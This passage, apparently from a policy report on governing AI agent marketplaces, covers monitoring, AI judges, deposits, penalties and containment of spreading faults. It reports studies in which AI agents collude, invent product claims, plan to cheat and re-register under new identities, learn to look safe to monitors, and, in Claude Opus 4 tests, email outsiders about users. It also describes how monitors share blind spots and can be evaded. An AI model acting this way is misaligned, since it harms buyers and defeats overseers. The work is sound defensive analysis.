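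| Daily sample | Chance of including any of the 20 agents' activity | What the overseer sees if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of agents | 18% | Usually one agent's side of its messages |
| 1% of exchanges | 85% | About two of the 190 messages, with both parties to each |
| 1% of connected groups | 1% | All 190 messages |

Suppose a group of agents on a platform is fixing prices. If the platform reviews a random sample of exchanges, it will probably catch a message or two from the scheme, but these may be hard to tell from normal business. Reviewing randomly chosen groups in full would reveal the whole scheme if the price-fixers were among them, but they rarely will be. It makes sense to combine the two approaches by recording only who dealt with whom for all agents, using those records to find groups that stand out, and examining those groups closely.

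Deciding where a group ends is difficult. If every agent deals with 50 others, following those ties two steps from one agent can reach 2,500 agents, and three steps can reach the whole market. The overseer therefore has to follow only unusually strong ties, which may leave out a member that was in contact just once.

Random sampling is better at detecting large groups. About 1,200 agents used the main message board in the July 2026 attack, so a random sample of 1% of all the agents would have included about 12 of them. Any one of these would have led a reviewer to the board.

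### Measures for the whole population

Detecting some signs requires data on every agent, but not much on each. The table lists measures that a platform operator could calculate daily and compare with past values.

| Measure | What it misses | What raises false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of recent changes: how many agents adopted nearly the same script or instruction | Agents that reach the same behaviour through different changes | A popular update; agents on one model that write the same script independently |
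| Concentration of trade: the sum of squared market shares, or the share of trade that goes round in closed loops | Small groups in a large market | A sale, a shortage or a better seller |
| Unusual shared channels: places where one agent writes and many agents with unrelated tasks read | Channels outside the platform | A new forum or software library that many agents have good reason to use |
| Correlated errors: how often two agents fail on the same task, compared with chance | Errors that nobody has recognised as errors | Difficult tasks, on which most agents fail |
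| Synchronised prices: how closely sellers' price changes match | High prices that never move | A change in costs that affects every seller |

Similar changes are now weaker evidence of copying because AI systems write more of the tools. Reid and colleagues cite work by the UK AI Security Institute on servers that offer tools to agents, where signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. When a few models write many of the scripts, two agents may have nearly identical ones without ever having been in contact.

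Two agents may fail on the same tasks only because those tasks are hard, so an overseer checking for correlated errors should compare agents on tasks of similar difficulty. If two agents each fail on 5% of tasks and their errors are unrelated, they should both fail on the same task 0.25% of the time. But suppose neither agent ever fails on the easy half of the tasks, and each fails independently on 10% of the hard half. Both will then fail on 0.5% of all tasks, twice the expected rate, although neither has influenced the other.

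Comparing agents in pairs also multiplies false alarms. A market of 100,000 agents contains about 5 billion pairs, so a test that wrongly flags one pair in a million would raise 5,000 false alarms. Testing only pairs that trade with each other or read the same channel removes most of these false alarms.

Outside data can show harm that agents' messages do not. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, which found that profit margins rose by about 36% in markets with two or three sellers after the sellers adopted pricing software. The programs did not rely on language models and had no explicit way to communicate, so a search of their messages would have found nothing. This comparison needs margin data from before the software was adopted, which a new agent marketplace would not have.

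In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues are mainly concerned that a group of agents could become more capable than any of its members. They propose tracking the hardest tasks that groups can solve and looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. A map of these clusters would need records of each agent's lineage to stay accurate as agents are copied, deleted and restarted. The researchers acknowledge that many of their proposals still need development, and nobody yet knows how many false alarms these measures would raise in a real market.

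Agents that learn from experience may adapt to a fixed threshold. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend that overseers keep the exact triggers confidential and vary them, as financial auditors do. This makes the measures more reliable but less fair to honest owners, who can't know in advance what will trigger an investigation. Reid and colleagues would also keep monitors' scores out of the agents' training, because an agent rewarded for a clean score may learn to look safe without being safe.

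### AI systems that judge other AI systems

At 10 million transactions a day, most monitors that read messages will be language models. Reid and colleagues warn that such a monitor may make the same mistakes as the system it is judging, or be too agreeable towards it. METR took this risk when it had GPT-5.6 Sol read transcripts of the July attack, since some of the agents ran on the same model.

Experiments support the concern. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how closely different models' mistakes resembled each other. Models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. The mistakes of more capable models were also more alike.

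Using a judge from another company helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

In the marketplace example, a second AI system might recheck everything that the first one passed. If it also caught 95% of harmful transactions and its errors were unrelated to the first system's, it would find nearly all of the five that the first had missed. If it shared three fifths of the first system's blind spots, it would find only two. In both cases, the overseer would probably see high agreement between the two systems and could mistake it for accuracy.

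Judges also tend to prefer their own output. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), Chen, Wei and colleagues tested this on mathematics, factual knowledge and programming questions with checkable answers. Strong models often preferred their own answers because those answers were better. The preference was harmful when a model had answered wrongly and still favored its own answer. Reasoning at length before giving a verdict reduced this bias. A marketplace should therefore avoid having a model judge agents that run on the same model, and should test every judge on cases where the right verdict is known.

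### Oversight of more capable systems

Oversight is also harder when the overseer is less capable than the system it oversees. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treats oversight as a contest between the two and rates both on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9%. The paper uses results from four games played by models to estimate how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap. The estimates allow for intermediate overseers, with each model checking one slightly stronger than itself.

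The estimated success rate was 51.7% in a debate game and 13.5% in Mafia, a game in which players try to identify hidden opponents. It was 10.0% when the overseer had to find a flaw deliberately hidden in code, and 9.4% in a war game. The rates fell further for stronger systems.

These estimates assume an opponent that is trying to win, which most shopping agents are not. A marketplace monitor also has evidence that the overseers in the games lacked, such as payment records and customers' complaints, and noticing a charge above $50 takes little ability. The results matter more for monitors that must judge an agent's reasoning or code. Tomašev and colleagues think weaker systems might be able to oversee stronger ones, but consider it unsettled whether this would be safe.

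### METR's view of Anthropic's monitoring

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives the most detailed recent account of such monitoring, covering agents that work inside the company. It describes automated monitors that read records of the models' work afterwards, and classifiers that block some actions before they happen. Anthropic judged that catastrophic harm from misalignment it knew about was likely to be mitigated, but rated mitigation as only "somewhat likely" for a serious, undetected fault that affected a model's behaviour everywhere.

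In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but they attributed this mainly to the limits of the models' abilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to believe that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

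This was a fairly light review, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report and did not test the monitors. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Their finding is still a warning for marketplaces, because Anthropic has unusual access to the agents it monitors. It trains the models, runs the computers and can read the full record of the agents' work, whereas a marketplace usually sees only orders and messages.

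Anthropic also included a review of its misalignment assessment written by Claude, the model family being assessed. Such a review may find real errors, but the evidence that models share mistakes is a reason not to count it as independent.

### Agents that report on other agents

Agents see things that a platform doesn't, such as whether the goods matched the description, so an overseer could ask them to report bad conduct. Suppose a seller deals with 100 agents a day, and each agent wrongly reports an honest seller 1% of the time and notices and reports a dishonest one 10% of the time. An overseer who investigates after five reports in a day would catch a dishonest seller on 98% of days and wrongly investigate an honest one on about one day in 300.

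This works only if the reports are independent. Agents may repeat reports they have read, and a single owner could easily supply all five reports, since owners on Moltbook had an average of 88 agents each. The overseer should count owners rather than agents and collect each agent's report before it can see the others. Reid and colleagues raise the same problem with Project NANDA, an effort at MIT to build a registry in which agents earn reputations. Its scores come partly from agents' reports about each other, so the agents being rated could also distort the ratings.

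An informant can also misjudge what it sees. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) describes tests in which the model sometimes emailed journalists or the authorities about apparent wrongdoing by its user, when its instructions encouraged it to take initiative. Anthropic warned that this could go wrong if a model had incomplete or misleading information. An agent that reports on a stranger's agent will usually know even less. Its reports are therefore better suited to starting an investigation than to proving a case, and should go to the platform operator rather than the public.

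Owners may also object to agents that report misconduct. Few people would choose a shopping agent that might report them, and a firm might worry that a supplier's agent was collecting evidence during a negotiation. Having agents report only the other party, and only for a short list of serious harms, would reduce this concern, but then only other people's agents would report an owner's misconduct.

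Instead of reporting bad conduct, some agents may refuse to trade, as the enforcers in Chassang's farming game did. A marketplace could record refusals and treat a sudden rise as a possible sign of bad conduct, although agents also refuse deals because the price is wrong.

### Costs to privacy and trade secrets

Every false alarm may lead a stranger to read about someone's private business. Suppose the 10 million daily transactions come from 10 million people who each make one purchase a day. With only the first monitor, someone who does nothing wrong has an 84% chance of having a purchase reviewed within a year. The second filter cuts this to 3.6% if its errors are unrelated to the first monitor's. People with rare illnesses or uncommon jobs would be reviewed more often, because they buy unusual things and monitors flag what is unusual.

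Chan and colleagues note that agents may be easier to monitor than people because one company often handles all their activity, but that a government or company could abuse this access. They suggest limiting how many records each party can see and how detailed those records are. Most measures of the whole population need only totals or records without names, so investigators would need to look up owners only in particular cases. For example, the US regulator of futures markets collects personal details only for traders above a certain volume, so that it can add up their trades across accounts and brokers.

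Organisations can also look for shared patterns without pooling their customers' data. Reid and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Swift, the international payments network, in which 13 banks worked together this way to improve fraud detection. Marketplaces could do the same with patterns of agent behaviour. But an overseer counting reports needs to know whether several suspicious accounts have one owner, which is harder to notice when the records have no names.

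Trade secrets restrict outside checks of the monitoring itself, to varying degrees. Four companies took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a trial assessment of the risks from agents used inside AI companies. With some exceptions that METR identified, they withheld nothing from the published version that was important to its conclusions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), however, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a list of the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, so readers know where they have to rely on its judgement.

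Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that safety standards cannot develop from such private judgement. No settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, so outsiders need to see the evidence to improve the methods. Her argument is strongest for risks that nobody yet knows how to measure. Catching fraud in a marketplace is easier to measure, and a platform could publish how many planted cases its monitors and reviewers caught, without revealing customers' data or its exact thresholds. Outsiders could compare platforms on these figures if an independent body chose the cases.

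## Setting market rules that make safe conduct pay

Even if monitoring catches 68 of every 100 harmful transactions, the other 32 are still profitable. A platform operator can discourage unsafe agents by lowering what their owners expect to earn from them. It might hold a deposit that the owner forfeits if the agent causes harm, or charge more for risky activity. These rules don't require access to an agent's memory, but most work only if someone notices the harm and can trace it to an owner.

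### Four layers, starting with the market

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection. Market design covers the rules of trade, such as deposits, charges and identities tied to legal owners. Baseline agent safety is the standard each agent must meet on its own, including resistance to malicious prompts and a reliable way for an authorised person to stop it. Under monitoring, people and software look for failures that the first two layers miss. Regulation adds what a market can't supply itself, such as liability law and agreements between countries.

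The four layers protect best if they fail for different reasons. If each one independently let through one harmful act in five, only one in 625 would get past all of them. If the monitors ran on the same model as the agents and missed exactly what the agents' own safeguards missed, those two layers would work as one, and one harmful act in 125 would get through.

Tomašev and colleagues give two main reasons for relying on markets. First, when many agents contribute to a harmful result, central oversight may be impossible, but prices and penalties can still affect every participant. Second, regulating visible transactions may be easier than aligning the hidden reasoning of a single powerful system. They argue more broadly that very capable AI may first appear as a network of specialised agents that buy skills from one another, leaving no single system to align. The case for market rules doesn't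 depend on this hypothesis, because ordinary shopping agents can already harm people who don't own them.

The table lists the main instruments and the kind of support each one has.

| Instrument | What the operator has to know | How it can fail | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry requirement | Who owns the agent, and whether this version passed its tests | The agent changes after entry | Analogy with licences and banks' identity checks |
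| Reputation | Which past conduct belongs to which agent | The owner starts again under a new name | Simulated markets with AI agents |
| Deposit | Whether harm occurred, and who caused it | The operator rarely detects harm, or the deposit is too small | Simulated markets with AI agents |
| Insurance | How likely harm is, and what it costs | Many insured agents fail together | Analogy with other insurance |
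| Charge on risky activity | How much harm the activity causes | The charge discourages useful work instead | Economic models; a simulated market that charged for long answers |
| Limit on speed or volume | Which agents share an owner | The owner spreads the activity over many agents | Analogy with stock exchanges |
| Refusal to trade with uncertified agents | Whether a certificate is genuine and current | Uncertified agents trade with one another | A simulated economy in which AI agents chose their partners |

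### How large a deposit has to be

Suppose an unsafe change, such as skipping a fraud check, earns the owner 100, and the operator catches it one time in ten. If the owner loses an amount L when caught, the expected penalty is 0.1 × L. The change stops paying only when

0.1 × L > 100, so L > 1,000

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) gives the general condition for deterring misconduct as pS ≥ Δπ, where p is the chance of a sanction, S is the loss it brings and Δπ is the extra profit from misconduct. If the operator takes back the 100 in extra profit from everyone it catches, a further loss of 900 is enough.

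The chance of detection depends on the kind of check. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for governing agent economies, gives assumed detection rates for work that has the right format but the wrong meaning. Comparing fingerprints would catch almost none of it, because the fingerprint matches the bad work the agent delivered. Comparing answers from several runs of the task would catch 33% to 67%, and human review 70% to 90%. For a gain of 100, the loss would have to be about 150 to 300 with repeated runs and 110 to 140 with human review, while no deposit would be large enough with fingerprints alone.

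A deposit that deters one breach may not deter several. An owner with 1,100 at stake who makes 20 unsafe changes at once gains 2,000 and can lose only 1,100, so the deposit has to grow with the amount of open business an agent has. Owners also should not be able to pledge the same money twice. *Collateral Architecture and Correlated Slashing in Liquid Restaking* (2026) analyses this problem in blockchain networks, where one deposit can back several services. If the same 1,100 covered three marketplaces, an owner who cheated once in each would gain 300 and have a 27% chance of being caught at least once, for an expected loss of only 298.

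Honest owners pay for this protection too. At an interest rate of 6%, locking up 1,100 costs 66 a year, and some small firms may not have the money.

### When a new identity is cheap

A fine imposed after the harm is weaker than a deposit, because the owner can avoid paying it. Suppose a breach earns the owner 100 and has a 10% chance of being detected. A fine of 1,500 makes the expected penalty 150, which exceeds the gain. But if the owner can abandon the agent's identity and register a new one for 20, the fine will go unpaid and the expected penalty falls to 2. A deposit avoids this problem as long as the operator holds the money until any harm would probably have been discovered.

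Reputation can partly replace a deposit. *AME* (2026), a proposal for crediting contributors in markets for generative AI, shows that the deposit can be smaller when a cheat would lose more future income. In the example, a deposit of 400 is enough if an owner who gets caught also loses 700 in future business. But if the owner can win back 500 of that business under a new identity, the total loss drops to 600 and the expected penalty to 60, so the unsafe change is profitable again.

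A good reputation can increase an agent's temptation to cheat. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that either works honestly for a fee or takes part of the money it is handling and starts again from a weaker position. An agent with a better reputation would lose more future income by cheating, but it also handles more of other people's money and so can take more.

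Suppose an agent handles 1,000 a month, earns a 5% fee and could steal 30%. Its owner counts next month's income as worth 90% of this month's, perhaps because the business might close. Honest work is then worth 50 / (1 − 0.9) = 500, and stealing once and leaving brings only 300, so honesty pays. Now suppose a new identity is free and immediately attracts 500 of business a month. The agent can steal 300 now and 150 every month afterwards, which is worth

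300 + 0.9 × 150 / (1 − 0.9) = 1,650

To make honesty pay again, the operator would have to make each new identity cost more than 115 or limit newcomers to about 74 of business a month. Both measures would also hurt honest newcomers.

The owner's patience also matters. If the owner valued next month's income at only 80% of this month's, honest work would be worth 250, less than the 300 from a single theft, and the gap would widen as the agent's business grew. The best-rated agents would then pose the greatest risk to the operator. A deposit equal to 25% of the money handled would remove the immediate gain from stealing, but Gatta and colleagues point out that an expensive deposit also makes honest work less rewarding.

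This is theory, but the conditions it describes exist. ERC-8004, a standard proposed in August 2025 for the Ethereum blockchain, gives each agent an identity and a public record of feedback without tying either to a verified person. Tomašev and colleagues would instead require each agent, and any agents it helps to create, to have a verified legal owner before entering the market.

### Deposits and complaints in simulated shops

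*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* tests a deposit of this kind, called a warrant, in a market where GPT-4o agents played both buyers and sellers. A seller earned $4 by honestly selling a high-quality item and $6 by passing off a poor one as high-quality. Sellers could back a description with an $8 warrant. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the description and collect the $8 if it was shown to be false, which left the seller with a $2 loss on the sale. Lying about a backed item earned less on average than honestly selling a high-quality one if buyers challenged more than a quarter of false descriptions.

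Counterfeit sales averaged 45.8 per run with reputation alone and 14.0 with warrants. With warrants, sellers' profits were also about a third higher, and buyers' benefits nearly doubled. Honest sellers gained because buyers bought more. The answers sellers gave before acting suggest why reputation was not enough. Every seller planned to cheat near the end of the game, when a bad rating would no longer matter, and about 63% showed an intention to start again under a new identity.

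*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* reports only five runs for each condition, and the benefit of warrants varied a lot with the set-up. In later trials, where sellers could message each other and faced financial pressure, they made fewer than ten counterfeit sales per run even without warrants. During a price war, warrants lowered average counterfeit sales only from 9.8 to 8.0 per run. The simulation also settled every challenge correctly, which a real marketplace could not do.

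Often the operator can't check a claim. It may know that buyers have complained about a "clinically tested" cream, but not whether anyone tested it. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed a reputation penalty for this situation. They first showed that telling models to be honest was not enough. Under competitive pressure, four models given that instruction still invented 63% to 80% of the features they added to product listings.

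The penalty ignores complaints up to a threshold, because some satisfied buyers complain by mistake. In the simulation about 5% did, and the threshold was 7.5%. Above the threshold, the penalty per complaint is 4.6 times as large for a top-rated seller as for a seller with no reputation, to make up for buyers checking trusted sellers less carefully. Honest sellers kept all their sales, compared with 89% to 96% under five other penalties. That result follows largely from the design, since the researchers chose the rate of mistaken complaints and could set the threshold to suit it.

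The penalty on its own barely changed what the sellers wrote. They became more honest only when a fall in their rating also triggered a short note to reconsider their recent changes. The share of invented features then fell by about 60 percentage points for two open models, and by 17 and 34 points for two closed ones. A generic note sent at the same moments had no effect. Sellers without lasting memory went back to inventing features as soon as their ratings recovered.

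So an agent may not respond to a penalty as the deposit calculation assumes. A marketplace could send such a note with each rating, but it couldn't make another company's agent read or remember it. The penalty still protected some buyers, because low-rated sellers lost customers whether or not they changed their behavior. In a real market, owners might also replace agents that kept losing money.

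### Fines for dividing up a market

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested enforcement against collusion. Two AI firms chose how much of two products to make, and could raise their profits by taking one product each instead of competing on both. The researchers used three models, GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in six pairings. Some firms had no rules, and some had a written ban on dividing the market. Others faced software that looked for signs of collusion and responded with warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, then suspension.

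| Condition (90 runs each) | Runs with severe collusion | Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% | 3.10 |
| Written ban | 44.4% | 3.02 |
| Enforced rules | 5.6% | 1.82 |

The written ban had little effect on collusion overall, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini firms colluded more with it than without it. Enforcement reduced collusion in all six pairings, but the threat of a fine was rarely enough to prevent it. The software had to act in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines.

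These figures probably overstate how much enforcement would reduce real collusion. The software triggered penalties using measures of concentration and specialisation, and the researchers scored the results with closely related measures. Firms could have improved their scores by avoiding the pattern the software was set to detect while keeping competition weak in some other way. Firms under enforcement also received a notice about their status every round, and the comparison does not separate the effect of the notices from the effect of the fines. Lee and colleagues add that such experiments often have only two agents and a fixed way of interacting, unlike an open market.

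Rules also seem to work less well when sellers are under urgent pressure. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) reports that oversight can curb collusion among AI sellers, but that urgency can lead them to keep coordinating prices even while they are being watched. This fits how poorly warrants performed during the price war. An operator should therefore test whether its penalties still work when profit margins are thin.

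### Certificates, insurance and speed limits

Entry requirements can put safer agents at a disadvantage. Suppose a tested agent costs $10 a month, including $1 for safety checks, and an untested one costs $9. If the checks mainly protect people other than the buyer, or buyers can't tell that they work, buyers will choose the $9 agent. Tomašev and colleagues want agents with safety certificates to command a higher price, but they concede that it isn't always possible to estimate the costs and risks of a complex task in advance.

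The operator can avoid the problem by making a certificate compulsory. Tomašev and colleagues would let only certified agents request high-stakes actions. In Chassang's farming game, individual farms that refused unsuitable partners lost about a quarter of their trades. An operator has an advantage over these farms because it can refuse unsuitable agents on everyone's behalf, although those agents can move to another marketplace. Whoever issues the certificates can also shut out competitors, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful interests or the agents might capture such central institutions.

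Insurers would charge more to cover riskier agents. If harm costs $10,000, the annual premium should be about $10 for an agent with a 0.1% chance of causing it in a year, and about $200 for one with a 2% chance. An insurer that couldn't tell the two apart would charge both about $105 if they were equally common, which would give owners of safe agents a reason to drop out. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that insurers could require particular safeguards and refuse to cover agents without them. If agents can modify themselves, the insurer would also need to know about changes made after the policy began.

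Shared faults are a greater difficulty. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 agents, each with a 1% chance of a claim in a year. It expects ten claims. If the agents fail independently, the number typically varies by about three. If their failures have a correlation of 0.2, it varies by about 45. A formula in *Collateral Architecture and Correlated Slashing in Liquid Restaking* explains why a larger pool doesn't solve this. The variance of total losses is proportional to

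ρ + (1 − ρ)H

where ρ is the correlation and H measures how concentrated the exposure is. Adding customers shrinks H towards zero but leaves ρ unchanged. Agents that run on the same few models may have a high ρ, so their insurer would need large reserves or a limit on how many customers could depend on one model.

A limit on speed is the simplest of these rules because it doesn't require anyone to recognise harm. If a faulty pricing rule loses $5 on each trade, an agent makes 200 trades a minute, and staff take half an hour to respond, the loss is $30,000. A limit of ten trades a minute would cut it to $1,500. The limit has to apply to each owner rather than each agent, since someone with 100 agents could otherwise make 1,000 trades a minute.

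Owners are unlikely to slow their agents down voluntarily. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that people will want their agents to negotiate ever faster to get the best deals. They later proposed limits that tighten automatically when trading accelerates or one group takes an unusual share of resources, starting with higher fees or slower access for the agents concerned.

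### Charges, and what Pinter's model implies for them

A charge makes an agent pay for harm it causes others. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a shared database that agents search. An agent that adds text 95% identical to existing entries makes everyone's searches slower and less accurate, so it would pay a high fee. An agent that adds new, verifiable information would pay little. They also suggest a tiny tax on each exchange between agents to discourage floods of messages.

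Agents have to be charged for the harm itself. The charge on tokens in Pilgrim and colleagues' market, for example, favoured agents that skipped their intermediate steps and got more answers wrong. A tax on messages could discourage an agent from asking its owner for permission.

Even a well-aimed charge can have side effects elsewhere in the economy. In Pinter's model, agents divert computing capacity from useful work, which raises the risk of a shared disaster. One example has two industries, called software and devices here. Software agents divert about 61% of their capacity and device agents about 0.25%. The table shows how a small charge on installed capacity changes the outcome. The figures are rates of change in the model's own units, not percentages.

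| Industry charged | Change in total diverted capacity | Change in human welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Software | −0.279 | +0.029 |
| Devices | +0.024 | −0.007 |
| Both | −0.256 | +0.022 |

A charge on software reduces capacity where agents waste most of it. A charge on devices leads firms to make fewer of them, which leaves software relatively plentiful and cheap. Useful work in software then earns less, so software agents divert more capacity away from it.

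A regulator that could not tell the industries apart would do better to charge both. The common charge raised welfare in all 27 versions of the example that Pinter tried, but the gain was small. A charge equal to 10% of the average marginal cost of installing capacity raised welfare by as much as a 0.047% rise in consumption would. Pinter cautions that setting a separate rate for each industry would require precise calibration.

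In the model, verification has similarly mixed effects. An example of verification is hidden tests that stop an agent from earning credit for work that only looks successful. Each firm benefits from controlling its own agents better. But when every firm verifies more, useful work expands, firms compete for the same workers and wages rise. Higher wages make useful work by AI less profitable, which partly undoes the improvement. More verification also lowers the risk of disaster, but this benefit may not outweigh the effect of higher wages, so requiring every firm to verify more would not necessarily make people better off.

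In Pinter's one-industry model, people gain if all firms move a little of their spending from new capacity to verification. Better control makes up for the smaller capacity, so useful output stays about the same at first, while agents divert less and a disaster becomes less likely. This result applies to small changes in spending. A single firm has too little reason to make the switch, because most of the reduction in shared risk benefits others. A regulator could encourage it, for example by letting firms deduct verification spending from a capacity charge.

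### Harm that nobody can price

The main objection to relying on incentives is that somebody has to detect the harm, trace its source and estimate its cost. A buyer notices when the wrong printer arrives, but people may not notice that a hundred sellers' agents have each learned not to cut prices. Even if somebody did, it would be hard to work out how much each one owed. When the chance of detection is close to zero, the loss needed to deter misconduct becomes too large to impose.

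Very large harms cause a different problem, because owners can't lose more than they have. Suppose a firm worth $50,000 runs an agent that could cause $10 million of damage. If the chance of detection is one in ten, the expected penalty is at most $5,000, so any unsafe change that earns more than that is still profitable. Compulsory insurance would help only if an insurer could estimate the risk of an event that has never happened.

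In addition to using prices, Tomašev and colleagues would separate the market from critical infrastructure, cap the capabilities that groups of agents can acquire, and have people check consequential outputs before they affect the outside world. They acknowledge that capable agents might overwhelm or manipulate the people checking. Still, for rare and severe harm, banning the dangerous action is a better starting point than charging for it, because a ban can work without anyone estimating the damage first.

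## Stopping a failure and restoring the population

A ban works only against foreseen dangers. When an unforeseen harmful change is already spreading, the overseer has to contain it and repair the affected agents. This takes six steps: decide that the problem has crossed a threshold, slow or halt activity, isolate the affected agents, trace what they passed on, restore clean versions, and reopen in stages.

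Delaying the early steps lets a harmful change spread to many more agents. If the change starts in 10 agents and the number affected doubles every hour, it reaches 10 × 2ᵗ agents after t hours, which is 640 after six hours and about 41,000 after 12.

Repair alone cannot keep up unless it starts early. Suppose the number of affected agents doubles every hour and staff can clean 100 an hour. If they start when 90 agents are affected, the number falls to 80 after an hour, then 60, then 20, then zero. If they start at 110, it rises to 120, 140 and 180, and keeps growing. In the example, the change spreads past 100 agents after about three hours and 20 minutes, and from then on the overseer has to stop the copying before repair can succeed.

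### Who has to act, and how fast

The target times in this table are rough, and suit a change that doubles every hour.

| Step | Who needs the power to act | Target time |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | A program, for fixed limits; a named person on duty, for everything else | Seconds for the program, 15 minutes for the person |
| Slow or halt activity | The platform operator | Seconds after the decision |
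| Isolate | The platform operator, for access to the market; owners and developers, for the agents themselves | Minutes |
| Trace | The platform operator, with records from owners and developers | An hour |
| Restore | Owners and developers | Hours or days |
| Reopen | A named person who did not carry out the repair | Days |

The table assumes that a platform has an operator, but the open web often has none. Reid and colleagues want human reviewers to be able to stop an agent, withdraw its tools and reverse actions that have not yet taken effect.

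People may still be too slow, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest that automated overseers may need some power to stop agents. A sensible compromise is to let a program impose a short pause that only a person can extend.

An organisation that can stop its agents may still be slow to do so. In July 2026, OpenAI controlled every computer its agents ran on. On 19 July, staff began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC, more than five and a half hours after an alert at 12:03. If the number of affected agents doubled every hour, 10 would become about 470 in that time. OpenAI has since announced a protocol that will specify who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve restoration. It will also list behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents.

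A list like this lets staff act before they understand what they are seeing. For a spreading change, how fast it spreads is a better trigger than how many agents have it. Forty agents may have the same new script just because an update is popular, but an untested change to spending rules that goes from 10 agents to 20 to 40 in successive hours justifies a pause.

### Trading halts since the flash crash

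Stock markets have long experience with automatic halts. On 6 May 2010, a fund manager's program began selling E-mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs can trade many times a second, bought at first and then sold heavily. Their selling raised the volume, so the fund manager's program sold faster. Soon the high-frequency traders were mostly trading contracts with each other.

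At 2:45:28 p.m., the exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds. During the pause, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders but could not trade, according to a study from the Institute for Financial Markets (IFM, 2011). Prices then steadied and began to recover. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51, so the pause worked without removing the original cause. The pause did not cover individual shares, some of which collapsed in the following minutes. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices over 60% away from earlier ones.

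The US stock-market regulator, the SEC, responded in June 2010 with a five-minute trading pause for any S&P 500 share that moved 10% or more within five minutes. In May 2012 the SEC approved a replacement, which stops trades outside a price band. For most large companies, the band normally extends 5% either side of the average price over the past five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. A fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 stops trading across the whole market for 15 minutes, unless it comes late in the day, and a fall of 20% stops it until the next day.

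An agent marketplace could copy several features of these rules. The thresholds are fixed in advance, the halt is automatic, and nobody has to find the cause first. A short pause can also break a loop in which fast programs react to each other.

But trading programs rarely copied each other's methods by message. They ran the same rules after the five-second pause as before it, and the pause had given buyers time to return. Agents that had stored a harmful script would still have it after a pause and would keep passing it to others. A halt in an agent market therefore mainly provides time for the later steps, and has to last until isolation is complete. Even in 2010, the right length was uncertain. An advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

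An agent shut out of one marketplace could also carry on in another. FINRA's *Guardrails for Market Volatility* explains that when one US market pauses trading in a stock, all the others must stop trading it too, but agent marketplaces have no such duty. Exchanges can also cancel trades, whereas some agent actions can't be undone, such as sending an email that someone has since read.

### Isolating agents and tracing what they passed on

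Stopping only the agent that caused a problem often doesn't contain the problem, because other agents have already used its output. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough et al., 2026) tests a system that records which agent read which output. After an alert, the system uses this record to trace the faulty output forward to everything that used it. It leaves alone any agent that read a file before the fault entered the file. If the alert concerns only a symptom, the system first works backwards to a short list of possible causes.

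The researchers introduced faults into teams of agents working across three sites. They compared Airlock with the controls in A2A (Google's protocol for communication between agents) and LangGraph (a framework for building agents).

| Response to faulty data | Runs with no harmful action after the alert | Healthy work kept without redoing it (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the faulty agent (A2A) | 12 of 42 | 94% |
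| Cancel everything (A2A) | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| Return to an earlier state and run again (LangGraph) | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Pause everything the fault reached (Airlock) | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Block selected actions and connections (Airlock) | 42 of 42 | 100% |

The two Airlock methods performed similarly here. In a harder test, where affected agents kept starting new tasks, the broad pause preserved 54% of healthy work, while the selective pause preserved all of it.

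These experiments also suggest that a late response is still worthwhile. By the time a late alert arrived, the fault had typically reached about half the tasks it would ever reach, but agents had issued only one of the 76 harmful actions that were still preventable. Blocking payments and other consequential actions first would therefore prevent much of the harm, even before anyone had found every affected agent.

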